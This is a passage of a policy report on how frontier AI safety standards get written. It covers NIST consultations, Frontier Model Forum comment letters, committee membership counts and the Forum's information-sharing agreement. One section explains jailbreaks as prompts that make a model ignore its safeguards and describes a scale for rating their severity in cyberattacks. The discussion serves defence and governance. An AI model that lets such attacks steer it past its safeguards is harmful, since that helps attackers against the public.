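SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, which gives standards bodies a way to influence those frameworks in the future. This gives standards much less legal force than the EU's presumption of conformity does, since a developer might comply by explaining that it incorporates very little. Still, it gives a body such as INCITS or the Frontier Model Forum a reason to have a text ready for developers to use.

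### What older risk standards already contained

To rule out a common source, anyone tracing a text needs to know which parts of a company framework were already in older standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Oxford, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards. It mainly uses ISO 31000, which covers risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies the same approach to AI. It also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on writing safety into standards, and ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices.

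General standards such as ISO 31000 and the company frameworks both assign responsibility for risk and provide for outside consultation and revisions, so a legal requirement for internal governance could have come from either. But the general standards do not explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents, and they rarely mention third-party stress tests or early warning signs that trigger deeper testing. If an official text on frontier AI includes these features, they are more likely to have come from the company frameworks than from ISO 31000.

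The risk standards and the company frameworks differ most in their thresholds. Under the standards, whether a risk is acceptable depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and some industries set a numerical limit. Aviation, for example, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A company framework typically uses a capability as the threshold instead, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and requires certain safeguards once a model has it. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave out how the capability translates into a probability of harm, and that it is unclear whether one company's levels for different dangers correspond to the same amount of risk.

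Gaps like this can have different causes, which call for different remedies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and sorts the unresolved problems into three types: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of something already agreed. The table lists the main gaps from the 2025 comparison. Its last column is this report's interpretation, based on those three types.

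| Stage | Established standards | Company frameworks | Likely kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility | Top management is accountable and must provide enough resources | Most name a person or committee but say little about resources | Poor implementation |
| Setting criteria | Likelihood and severity, sometimes with numbers | Descriptions of dangerous capabilities | Lack of consensus, because nobody has good data on how often such harm would occur |
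| Identifying risks | A structured search for all reasonably foreseeable risks | Usually a list fixed in advance | Conflict with established practice |
| Analysing risks | Several techniques that complement each other | Mostly tests of the model, with an unclear link to real harm | Lack of consensus |
| Deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Guide 51 wants a decision both before and after safeguards | Some make both comparisons, as Microsoft does | Poor implementation |
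| Treating risks | A justified plan and a check on what risk remains | Detailed safeguards, such as staged release, but few plans for applying them | Poor implementation |

A standards committee could address poor implementation by writing the missing step into its text. But it cannot write in the data needed to estimate the probability that a chatbot's advice leads to a successful attack. If the committee insists on numbers anyway, it may get invented ones, but accepting descriptions instead makes the standard much less repeatable.

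The comparison covers what five companies published by 2025, and they may do more internally. In the 2026 paper, Ziosi and colleagues warn that a stage with few listed problems may have few because people understand it too poorly to describe them, so a short list is not a sign of maturity. Both papers were written to inform future standards, and the 2025 one ends each stage with recommendations for frontier AI. When INCITS's frontier AI project produces a draft, a researcher could check it against those recommendations to trace the paper's influence.

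### The 2024 letter on misuse

In July 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute published draft guidelines on managing the misuse of "dual-use" models, which have both beneficial and dangerous applications. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) replied in September with four main requests. NIST published a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January.

The Forum wanted NIST to say explicitly that developers should assess marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that from existing tools such as search engines and other models. The second draft put more emphasis on marginal risk, but the Forum's letter may not have caused the change. The first draft had already told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with other available resources. NIST could also easily have taken the term from the National Telecommunications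 and Information Administration, which is in the same government department and whose explicit definition the letter quotes.

The choice of baseline affects how much risk a rule allows over time. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by less than 5 percentage points over existing tools. Five successive models that each add 4 points would all pass, but together they would raise the chance by 20 points. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged this problem in 2025, calling it "risk creep". It also gave the case against a fixed baseline, which is that it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones continue releasing models.

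The Forum asked what kind of outside expert NIST had in mind, and suggested people such as virologists with laboratory experience. The second draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, according to the official notice, as recorded by FR Tracker (2025). These appendices made the guidelines more specific to each field, but the Forum had asked about experts' qualifications, so this is at best a partial match.

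The remaining requests concerned disclosure and the difference between models and systems. NIST's first draft advised developers to document their tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them. The Forum wanted a clearer warning that such detail could help attackers or leak into training data, and suggested publishing some test questions while withholding the rest. It also wanted NIST to distinguish a model from the finished system around it, which may have extra safeguards. Both requests are hard to score because the Forum mostly asked NIST to "elaborate" and offered no replacement wording, so almost any added sentence on the subject could pass for a response. Proposing exact wording would make a body's influence easier to show later.

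Other organisations also commented on the same draft. SIIA, a software trade association, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance. Chan and Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked NIST to specify which models the guidelines covered. Afterwards the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), welcomed several changes that matched its own earlier feedback. Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, reports that feedback from more than 70 experts went into the revision. Because these claims can all be true at once, none of them establishes what a single commenter changed.

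### Zero drafts and the 2025 letter

NIST's zero drafts are better suited to tracing because the agency asks for comments before it writes a full text. It first asks the public which topics to take up and what to include, then publishes a concept paper or outline for comment. After that, it writes a draft, revises it and submits it to a standards developer. The pilot covers two topics: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

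NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes the planned route for the testing draft, which goes to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States on the ISO and IEC committee SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a project and SC 42 accepts, the usual consensus process begins, and NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than any typical contributor. The committee may therefore remove a clause that a commenter persuaded NIST to include. But having the clause in the first text should still help, since later participants have to argue for removing it.

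Frontier Model Forum (2025) commented on the outline that September. NIST has been slow to follow up, so we can write down what would count as adoption before seeing the result.

| Request | What the outline already had | What would count as adoption |
|---|---|---|
| A separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI | Plans for one appendix of worked examples and one of methods | A frontier appendix, especially one using the Forum's categories, such as "bottleneck" and "threat-simulation" assessments |
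| Send the draft to SC 42 | The same route, through INCITS/AI | Nothing, because the plan came before the letter |
| Explain why general-purpose capabilities are hard to specify in advance | A general discussion of complex and unpredictable AI systems | A passage contrasting narrow with general-purpose models |
| Distinguish models from systems | Mentions of both, but no explicit definitions | Definitions, and separate approaches to testing each |
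| Explain marginal risk | Nothing about it in the list of challenges | A method for comparing a model with existing tools |
| Set rules for involving specialists | Advice to draw on social science | A procedure for finding and using specialists such as virologists |
| Say whether the standard covers conformity assessment, the checking of a product against a standard | A mention of it as one reason to evaluate a system | A clear statement either way |

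The SC 42 request shows how easily a careless comparison can mislead. If SC 42 eventually takes up the draft, someone who reads only the letter and the final standard will mistakenly credit the Forum's influence.

By 30 July 2026, more than ten months after the comment deadline, NIST still listed only the outline for the testing topic, so the other requests could not yet have appeared in a draft. The scope on the same page is a slightly bad sign for the Forum, which mainly asked for detailed guidance on one class of model. NIST still planned a general framework that would not focus on specific testing methods because, according to the outline, the field is moving too fast for technical detail to be ready for a standard.

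NIST may also meet a request in a different document. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports a separate draft on benchmark tests of language models. NIST published another draft on evaluation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), in August, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in November. "Uplift" usually means the extra help a system gives compared with other tools, so the November draft covers the same subject as the Forum's marginal-risk request. But searching every later NIST document will produce more chance matches, so it would be fairer to decide in advance which documents count.

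Organisations can reach NIST's drafters in other ways besides written comments. The agency's slides on the project mention email, listening sessions run by outside organisations, a coordination working group and NIST's AI consortium. The Frontier Model Forum joined the AI Safety Institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024, so it could take part in discussions as well as send letters. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that one of the consortium's task groups gave feedback on federal guidance about AI incidents. Comparing documents cannot reveal such feedback unless NIST publishes it.

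### Counting adopted requests

No published study appears to have measured text reuse or counted adopted amendments across the rules for frontier AI. The closest evidence is the AI Alliance's claim that "many" of its requests succeeded and the Center for AI Policy's claim that "several" of its own did, but neither claim includes the number that failed.

A useful count would separate requests that only one body made from those that others shared. Suppose a body made 40 requests, the draft had already met 10 of them, and the agency then adopted 12 of the other 30, a success rate of 40%. If other commenters had also asked for 9 of those 12, only 3 of the adopted requests were unique to this body, and the agency might have thought of those by itself.

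Software could do some of the matching, but it would miss a good deal because terms change. The same idea has appeared as a "responsible scaling policy", a "safety framework", a "safety and security protocol" and a "frontier AI framework". Federal usage has changed too. ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, which explains the "SI" in the title of NIST's uplift draft. A program that searched for the older phrase would miss such documents, so a person would need to check the matches and look for any it missed.

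A body could estimate its own influence by running an experiment. It could prepare 40 requests that it cared about equally, submit a random 20 and withhold the rest. If the agency adopted 9 of the 20 submitted requests and made 6 of the 20 withheld changes anyway, the estimated effect of asking would be 15 percentage points. With so few requests, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so the body would have to repeat the experiment over several consultations. It would also have to withhold half of its good ideas, which is probably why nobody does this.

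## Head counts and interviews: who takes part and who is heard

Researchers have counted committee members and interviewed participants to learn who attended the meetings and whose suggestions the drafters took seriously, which comparing drafts cannot show. The fullest evidence concerns JTC 21, a committee that two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. It writes the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, which cover high-risk systems in areas such as education and the workplace rather than frontier models as such. The case is still useful because companies have a strong reason to attend when a standard will have legal force.

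### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. The best-known count is in *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU. The group searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on JTC 21, or whose involvement others mentioned, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the sample. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 were outside these groups.

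The sample covers only part of the committee. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU puts the number above 300. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) nevertheless describes the sample as "the 143 members taking part". If the committee had 300 members, the share from companies and consultancies could be anything from 26% to 78%, depending on who was missing from the sample. Consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership, because committee work helps them win clients, but the campaign group sees no reason to think that some kinds of people advertised it more than others.

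In March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness, led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), also sent participants a questionnaire. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), it covered the interests they represented, their experience and the time they spent, among other things. The results are on an internal platform, but the European Commission described them in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply gives no percentages or response rate, and a year earlier the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

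Both counts could be right, because only 38% of the people in the LinkedIn sample worked directly for corporations. If the 29 others came from public authorities or similar bodies, only seven of the 24 consultants would have to call themselves independent for the non-industry groups to reach a majority. Consultants do not have to declare publicly which interests they represent, so the headline figure depends heavily on how they are classified, which outsiders cannot check.

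### National and international committees

National standards bodies vote in JTC 21, and each decides its position in a national "mirror" committee. A few of these committees publish their members' names, so Corporate Europe Observatory could count the members without relying on LinkedIn.

| Body | Basis of the count | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | LinkedIn search, 143 people | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
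| French mirror committee | Published list | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| British mirror committee | Published list, 89 people | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Dutch mirror committee | Published list, 52 members | 58% | Not given | Not given |
| ISO standards work in general | Study from 2004 | About half, including consultants | Under 10% | 3% |

The industry share is similar throughout, which makes the 55% figure more believable. Civil society has a smaller share of the French and British committees, which help decide how their countries vote, than of the JTC 21 sample. It seems to have had more success joining discussions than joining the bodies that control votes.

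Corporate Europe Observatory found no figures for ISO and IEC more recent than the 2004 study's, so it looked at who held the senior posts in SC 42, the two bodies' joint AI committee. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. Even a full membership list might not show who takes part. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* records which of India's experts have been active. Of the first four people listed for the foundational standards group, two had offered to contribute and then not responded further.

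In the United States, NIST named more than 200 founding members of its AI consortium in February 2024. These members are organisations, so a developer with a large team counts the same as a charity with one volunteer.

### What a systematic count looks like

Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, had much better data, because the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the affiliations of the people in its groups. W3C says it does not collect participants' data, to preserve their privacy, but it can still disclose whom they represent. In July 2024 the researchers downloaded the membership of 195 groups and had a language model sort the member organisations into six sectors, including large companies, small companies and universities. When they checked 60 of the classifications by hand, 87% were correct. They published their data and analysis, so anyone can repeat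 the count.

Large companies supplied 69% of the representatives of W3C's member organisations. Google had 693 people in W3C's groups, about three times as many as Microsoft, which came second. In the groups that W3C restricts to members, staff and invited experts, 20 of the 397 organisations supplied half of all representatives.

The study measures this concentration with a Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation sends the same number of people and approaches 1 if a single organisation sends nearly everyone. The index was 0.68 in the restricted groups and 0.44 in those open to anyone. Xavier and colleagues suggest that W3C's membership fee may select for larger organisations or those keener to influence its standards.

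Each organisation has one vote regardless of how many people represent it, but Google's 693 representatives can still help it in other ways. A company with people in many groups can coordinate its positions, and several colleagues making the same point in one meeting can give the impression of wide support. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that writing, editing and chairing, which a count of representatives does not measure, may also have a significant effect on the result.

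An overall count can also hide large differences between groups. The researchers used a statistical method for finding topics in texts, treating each organisation as a document and each group it joined as a word. The 38 largest groups fell into five topics, such as payments and accessibility, and 91% of organisations had more than half of their representatives in a single topic. A small organisation could therefore matter a good deal in its own area. Similarly, industry's share of JTC 21 as a whole is weak evidence of its share of the working group that writes a particular clause.

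Participants also differ in how much access they get. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much closer to frontier safety than JTC 21's standards are. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the drafting, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that the other participants did not attend. A head count of participants would therefore make the process look more balanced than it was.

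### What people inside the committees report

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. Because the group chose the interviewees and several remained anonymous, their accounts are better evidence of how influence works than of how common it is.

An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. National AI committees can have from dozens to more than a hundred members, so the writers may be a very small and unrepresentative share of the members. Another expert had seen people from seven countries voice similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. This can happen because a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch.

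Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standards work, described how a company's internal policy becomes a draft. The committee often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so whoever already has a written policy can shape the draft. If the theory's early-draft advantage works this way, frontier developers will start ahead in any committee on safety frameworks, because they have already written their own.

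Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The rules require the head of a delegation to present the position that the national committee agreed on. An anonymous JTC 21 expert thought that a delegate could still have influence through how they said things, for example by abstaining in a way that prompted others to object.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups. He is a more credible source on this point than a campaigner, because a chair has little reason to make his own committee look unbalanced. Civil society participants said that they were active in the working groups and were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that the impact would become clear only after the votes.

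An older interview study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), looked at AI policy more widely. It interviewed 17 experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research and nine information management. These counts show which channels experts worry about, but an expert can name a channel without having seen it change a rule.

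Büthe and Mattli could survey companies in several countries because product standards affect so many of them. There are too few frontier developers for that, so researchers studying frontier standards would have to survey individual participants. They could ask each participant when they first saw a draft, what change they wanted and whether the final text included it. The JTC 21 questionnaire covered participants' backgrounds and time commitments, which helps in judging representation but doesn't show whose changes were adopted.

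### The cost of taking part, and attempts to reduce it

Participants may have to pay membership fees to a national body, but these are not a significant barrier for a multinational. Experts typically also pay for their own travel and hotels. In 2025, JTC 21 met in Stavanger in May and in Copenhagen for four days in November, and SC 42 met in Delhi and Sydney. ETUC reported that none of the contributors to the inclusiveness newsletter managed to attend the Sydney meeting in person, so they worked from its documents.

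Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback and participating actively in meetings was a full-time job. Someone from a non-profit organisation took nine months to get access to documents, and then had to work alongside people with twenty years' experience of the procedures. Civil society groups that also want to follow international work must repeat much of this effort, because a place at CEN and CENELEC does not automatically give them one at ISO and IEC.

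The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standards work. According to the European Commission, the average annual grants for all their standards work, in AI and everything else, are:

| Organisation | Interest | Average annual grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
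| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Seems mainly to monitor the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group and takes part in several working groups |

The Commission's 2025 evaluation found that EU money mostly offsets these organisations' costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. The two may have different amounts of work in mind, since a grant can cover an organisation's current work but not the work it would need to do to keep up with a large company. If a specialist costs €100,000 a year, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four people to work on every standard that affects workers.

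The grants seem to have done more than increase attendance. Small Business Standards runs the working group responsible for some of the main texts, although it represents companies too. However, none of the four funded organisations has a vote. The evaluation found that they participated more in technical discussions, which is evidence that funding increases their presence. It did not establish whether the drafters accept more of their proposals.

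Other organisations, such as the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, attend with liaison status, which lets them contribute without belonging to a national delegation. Representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit, attended the Copenhagen meeting as members of their national delegations. That route should give a safety group more influence, because the group can help shape a position that carries a vote.

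A newer remedy works through national committees. ANEC set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries in early 2025 with money from the European AI & Society Fund, according to ETUC. It trains them to join their national mirror committees. France's standards body is preparing training materials with EU support, and the inclusiveness newsletter had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had recommended in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that the EU fund a wider range of civil society groups. There is still no public evidence that any of these measures has changed the wording of a standard.

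Pressure to finish quickly can undo some of this work. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form small groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to be published without a final formal vote if the public enquiry vote was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) presents the measures as exceptional and reaffirms the commitment to inclusive standards. But newly trained consumer representatives are unlikely to count as already active. ETUC reported that some experts raised concerns and that the chair prepared a plan to take those concerns into account.

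### Does a company majority mean company control?

Companies that supply most of the people on a consensus committee can be sure of getting the standards they want only if they all want the same thing and nobody else can reject the result. Critics of these committees often conclude that companies must be getting the standards they want from the membership and the consensus rule alone.

Even a united majority might not have enough votes to pass a standard. If each of the 143 people in the LinkedIn sample had a vote and a standard needed two-thirds, or 96, the 78 people from companies and consultancies would be 18 votes short. Blocking a standard would take only 48 votes, which the 54 corporate representatives could supply alone. In practice the national bodies vote, but a company bloc of this size would still find it easier to block a strict standard than to pass a weak one.

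The 54 probably wouldn't all agree. More than half worked for European companies, in industries as different as telecoms and medical devices, and most of those companies had one representative. US corporations supplied nearly a quarter of the 54, or roughly one in ten of the whole sample. A medical-device company that builds on another company's model may want the supplier to document it thoroughly, while the supplier would rather avoid the expense.

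Some complaints about imbalance also come from within the industry. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, report unequal participation and influence in standards committees and worry about barriers for start-ups. Kilian runs an AI testing company and is on the board of the German AI Association. Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, an investment firm.

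Companies that disagree about much else can still share a preference for light obligations. Hallensleben said that many stakeholders prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. The web study offers some evidence that large companies have common interests, because they were the only sector whose members chose significantly similar groups. But two rivals may join the same group to oppose each other, so similar attendance shows only that they care about the same subjects.

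One dispute on JTC 21 is evidence against company control. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to meet the AI Act's quality management requirement by using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI within an organisation. The committee decided to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where European law required. The European Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting the requirement. The companies did not get what they wanted, although the argument delayed the work by more than a year. They also faced a regulator that could refuse to recognise the result. A purely voluntary standard for frontier AI would lack that check.

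Comments on the drafts would be a better test of company control than membership figures. In late 2025 one JTC 21 working group was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its risk-management draft. A researcher who knew each commenter's employer could sort such requests by whether they would make the standard tougher, weaker or merely clearer, and compare their success rates. If requests that companies jointly opposed nearly always failed, while those that divided companies succeeded about as often as any others, that would be good evidence of control.

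Outsiders cannot currently run this test. JTC 21's platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for talks on whether the Commission has the legal means to require more openness.

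## Case reports: bodies made up of AI developers

On JTC 21, companies had to share the drafting with national delegations, unions and consumer groups. Frontier developers have also set up their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, where they can agree on a text without persuading anyone else, and three of them are now planning another. The Forum's history shows what rival developers have managed to agree on, but not what they would have done without it.

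### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (Confino, 2023) called it a trade organisation and possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that does not lobby. Its tax status, 501(c)(6), is the American category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because American lobbying rules mainly concern legislation, and the Forum has sent its published comments to federal agencies.

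The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires companies to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and intend to contribute. Specifically, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and publish guidelines for dealing with them. It must also show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and fund the Forum's work for at least three years. These conditions apply at entry, and the published criteria mention no later audit or expulsion. In terms of club theory, the Forum screens applicants but has no visible way to stop members from shirking.

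For membership purposes, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If the best model of that age scores 60 on a benchmark and the newest leading model scores 90, a new model that scores 65 would meet the definition. The rule therefore admits developers up to about a year behind the leader, and the threshold rises as the field advances.

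Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six, one from each member. Four of the six work in policy or public affairs, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs, so most of the people who oversee the Forum are not the people who test models. At the launch, the founders also planned an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director, Chris Meserole, and the members' board.

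Members' fees fund the Forum. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If an experienced employee costs $200,000 a year, $3 million pays for 15 people and nothing else, so the Forum has to rely on its members for most of its expertise. Its biosafety group, for example, brings together experts from inside and outside the member companies every two months, and three of the Forum's briefs drew on those meetings.

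The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant supported a 322-question test on troubleshooting virus research that regulators and academics can use as well as companies. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The arrangement is now less independent because a body that developers control helps decide which independent tests of their models get money, though the grants themselves may be sensible.

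### What members tell one another

A method that gets past one company's safeguards will often work on another company's model, so a warning from a rival can be valuable. In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share such warnings. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
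- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The scope is deliberately limited to major risks to public safety and national security. Even so, the members took 20 months from the Forum's founding to sign the agreement. They spent roughly the last year working out the scope and legal protections with their lawyers.

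The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the arrangement to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned a trial with frontier companies outside its membership, and said it would build channels to governments "as needed". Its founding mandate covered governments as well as companies, so the work with governments is well behind the rest.

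It is unclear how much the agreement has improved safety. The update credits it with supporting members' efforts to secure their models, but gives no count of warnings and no example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one. Some information would have spread anyway. Before the agreement, Anthropic was already publishing research on jailbreaks, OpenAI was publishing threat reports, and the Forum made sure that researchers at other companies knew about both. Better evidence would compare how quickly members fixed flaws they heard about through the Forum with how quickly they fixed similar flaws they found themselves. Because the scheme is voluntary, a member can also receive warnings while giving few, and a count by member would show whether this happens.

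The channel may also serve commercial purposes. A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese rivals that train models on the companies' outputs. This second-hand account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the companies can argue that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but they would have a strong commercial reason to stop the copying even if it posed no danger.

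### From the Forum to an accredited committee

The Forum's reports are not binding and have no standing outside its membership. In 2026 it began working through INCITS, the accredited standards developer whose procedure is described in the first section. Project INCITS 594202x, "Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", covers risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. The framework is meant to cover every stage of risk management, from identifying risks to monitoring them.

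In its June call for participants, ANSI quoted Meserole and the chair of the INCITS AI committee in support of the project. Meserole was also due to moderate a session on it at ANSI's July conference, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum therefore has close ties to the project, although ANSI did not say in the call who proposed it.

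Anyone from industry, government, academia or civil society may contact INCITS to take part. In June the work was still at the recruiting stage and drafting had not begun, so a text for public comment was some way off.

The Forum gives up a good deal of control by taking this route. Six companies can approve any wording they like among themselves, but at INCITS they must answer every objection in writing, and other interests have votes. In return, they could get a standard that courts, customers and state regulators take more seriously than a trade body's report. California's SB 53, for example, already requires developers to explain how they use national standards.

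The Forum starts with an advantage because it has already published technical reports on thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and outside assessment. The Berkeley centre, also a participant, produced the standards profile for general-purpose AI by Barrett, Newman and colleagues, which covers many of the same topics. When a draft appears, readers can compare its vocabulary with that of these documents. "Enabling capability threshold" would be a good phrase to look for, because the Forum uses it and few others do.

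### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are when they help with cyberattacks. Companies already have their own scales, so one company might call a jailbreak serious and another might call it moderate. The Forum modeled its scale on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

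Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* explains that a rater gives a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The last two columns here are invented examples.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards | 2 | 0 |
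| Capability scope | It works for one action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort, and the attack is automated | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money or special access | Anyone can look it up | 2 | 3 |

The framework adds the severity and likelihood scores and turns the result into a final rating from low to critical, with a floor and a ceiling set by the capability-gain score. Jailbreak A has a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 5, for a total of 8. Jailbreak B has a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 6, for a total of 9, but its capability-gain score is 0 because it gives attackers nothing they don't already have. That score keeps B's rating at low, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use, rather than letting it rank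 above A. Developers can handle B through company policies and ordinary security ratings.

Adding severity and likelihood scores can reflect expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. This works if each extra point stands for roughly the same multiple, such as ten times the damage or ten times the chance, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. The written descriptions of 0 and 3 don't establish that the steps are this regular, so a total is best used to sort jailbreaks into rough groups, and a difference of one point probably means very little.

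The baseline also changes over time, because capability gain is measured against the tools available at the time of the rating. A jailbreak that scores 2 in 2026 might score 0 in 2028 if freely available models have caught up by then. Security teams need this kind of score to decide what to fix this week, but it is a poor measure of whether the world is getting safer, because ratings could fall while attackers become more capable. This is a form of the "risk creep" that the Forum acknowledged in 2025.

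The Forum's scale resembles one that Anthropic developed with outside partners and published as an early draft in July 2026. Both use a moving baseline and count only jailbreaks that improve on the cyber capabilities already available. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar, but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. If Anthropic did help, the text went from one company's draft to an industry-wide proposal in about four months.

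The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. The most useful response might be a trial in which several companies independently rate the same 50 jailbreaks. If their ratings differed widely, the scale's descriptions would need more work, regardless of whether the arithmetic is sound.

Like the railway gauge, information sharing and a common scale benefit each member if the others take part, and neither requires anyone to delay a product. The Forum has published less that would require a delay. Its members agree, for example, that thresholds should exist, but each company still sets its own and decides whether it has crossed them.

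### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

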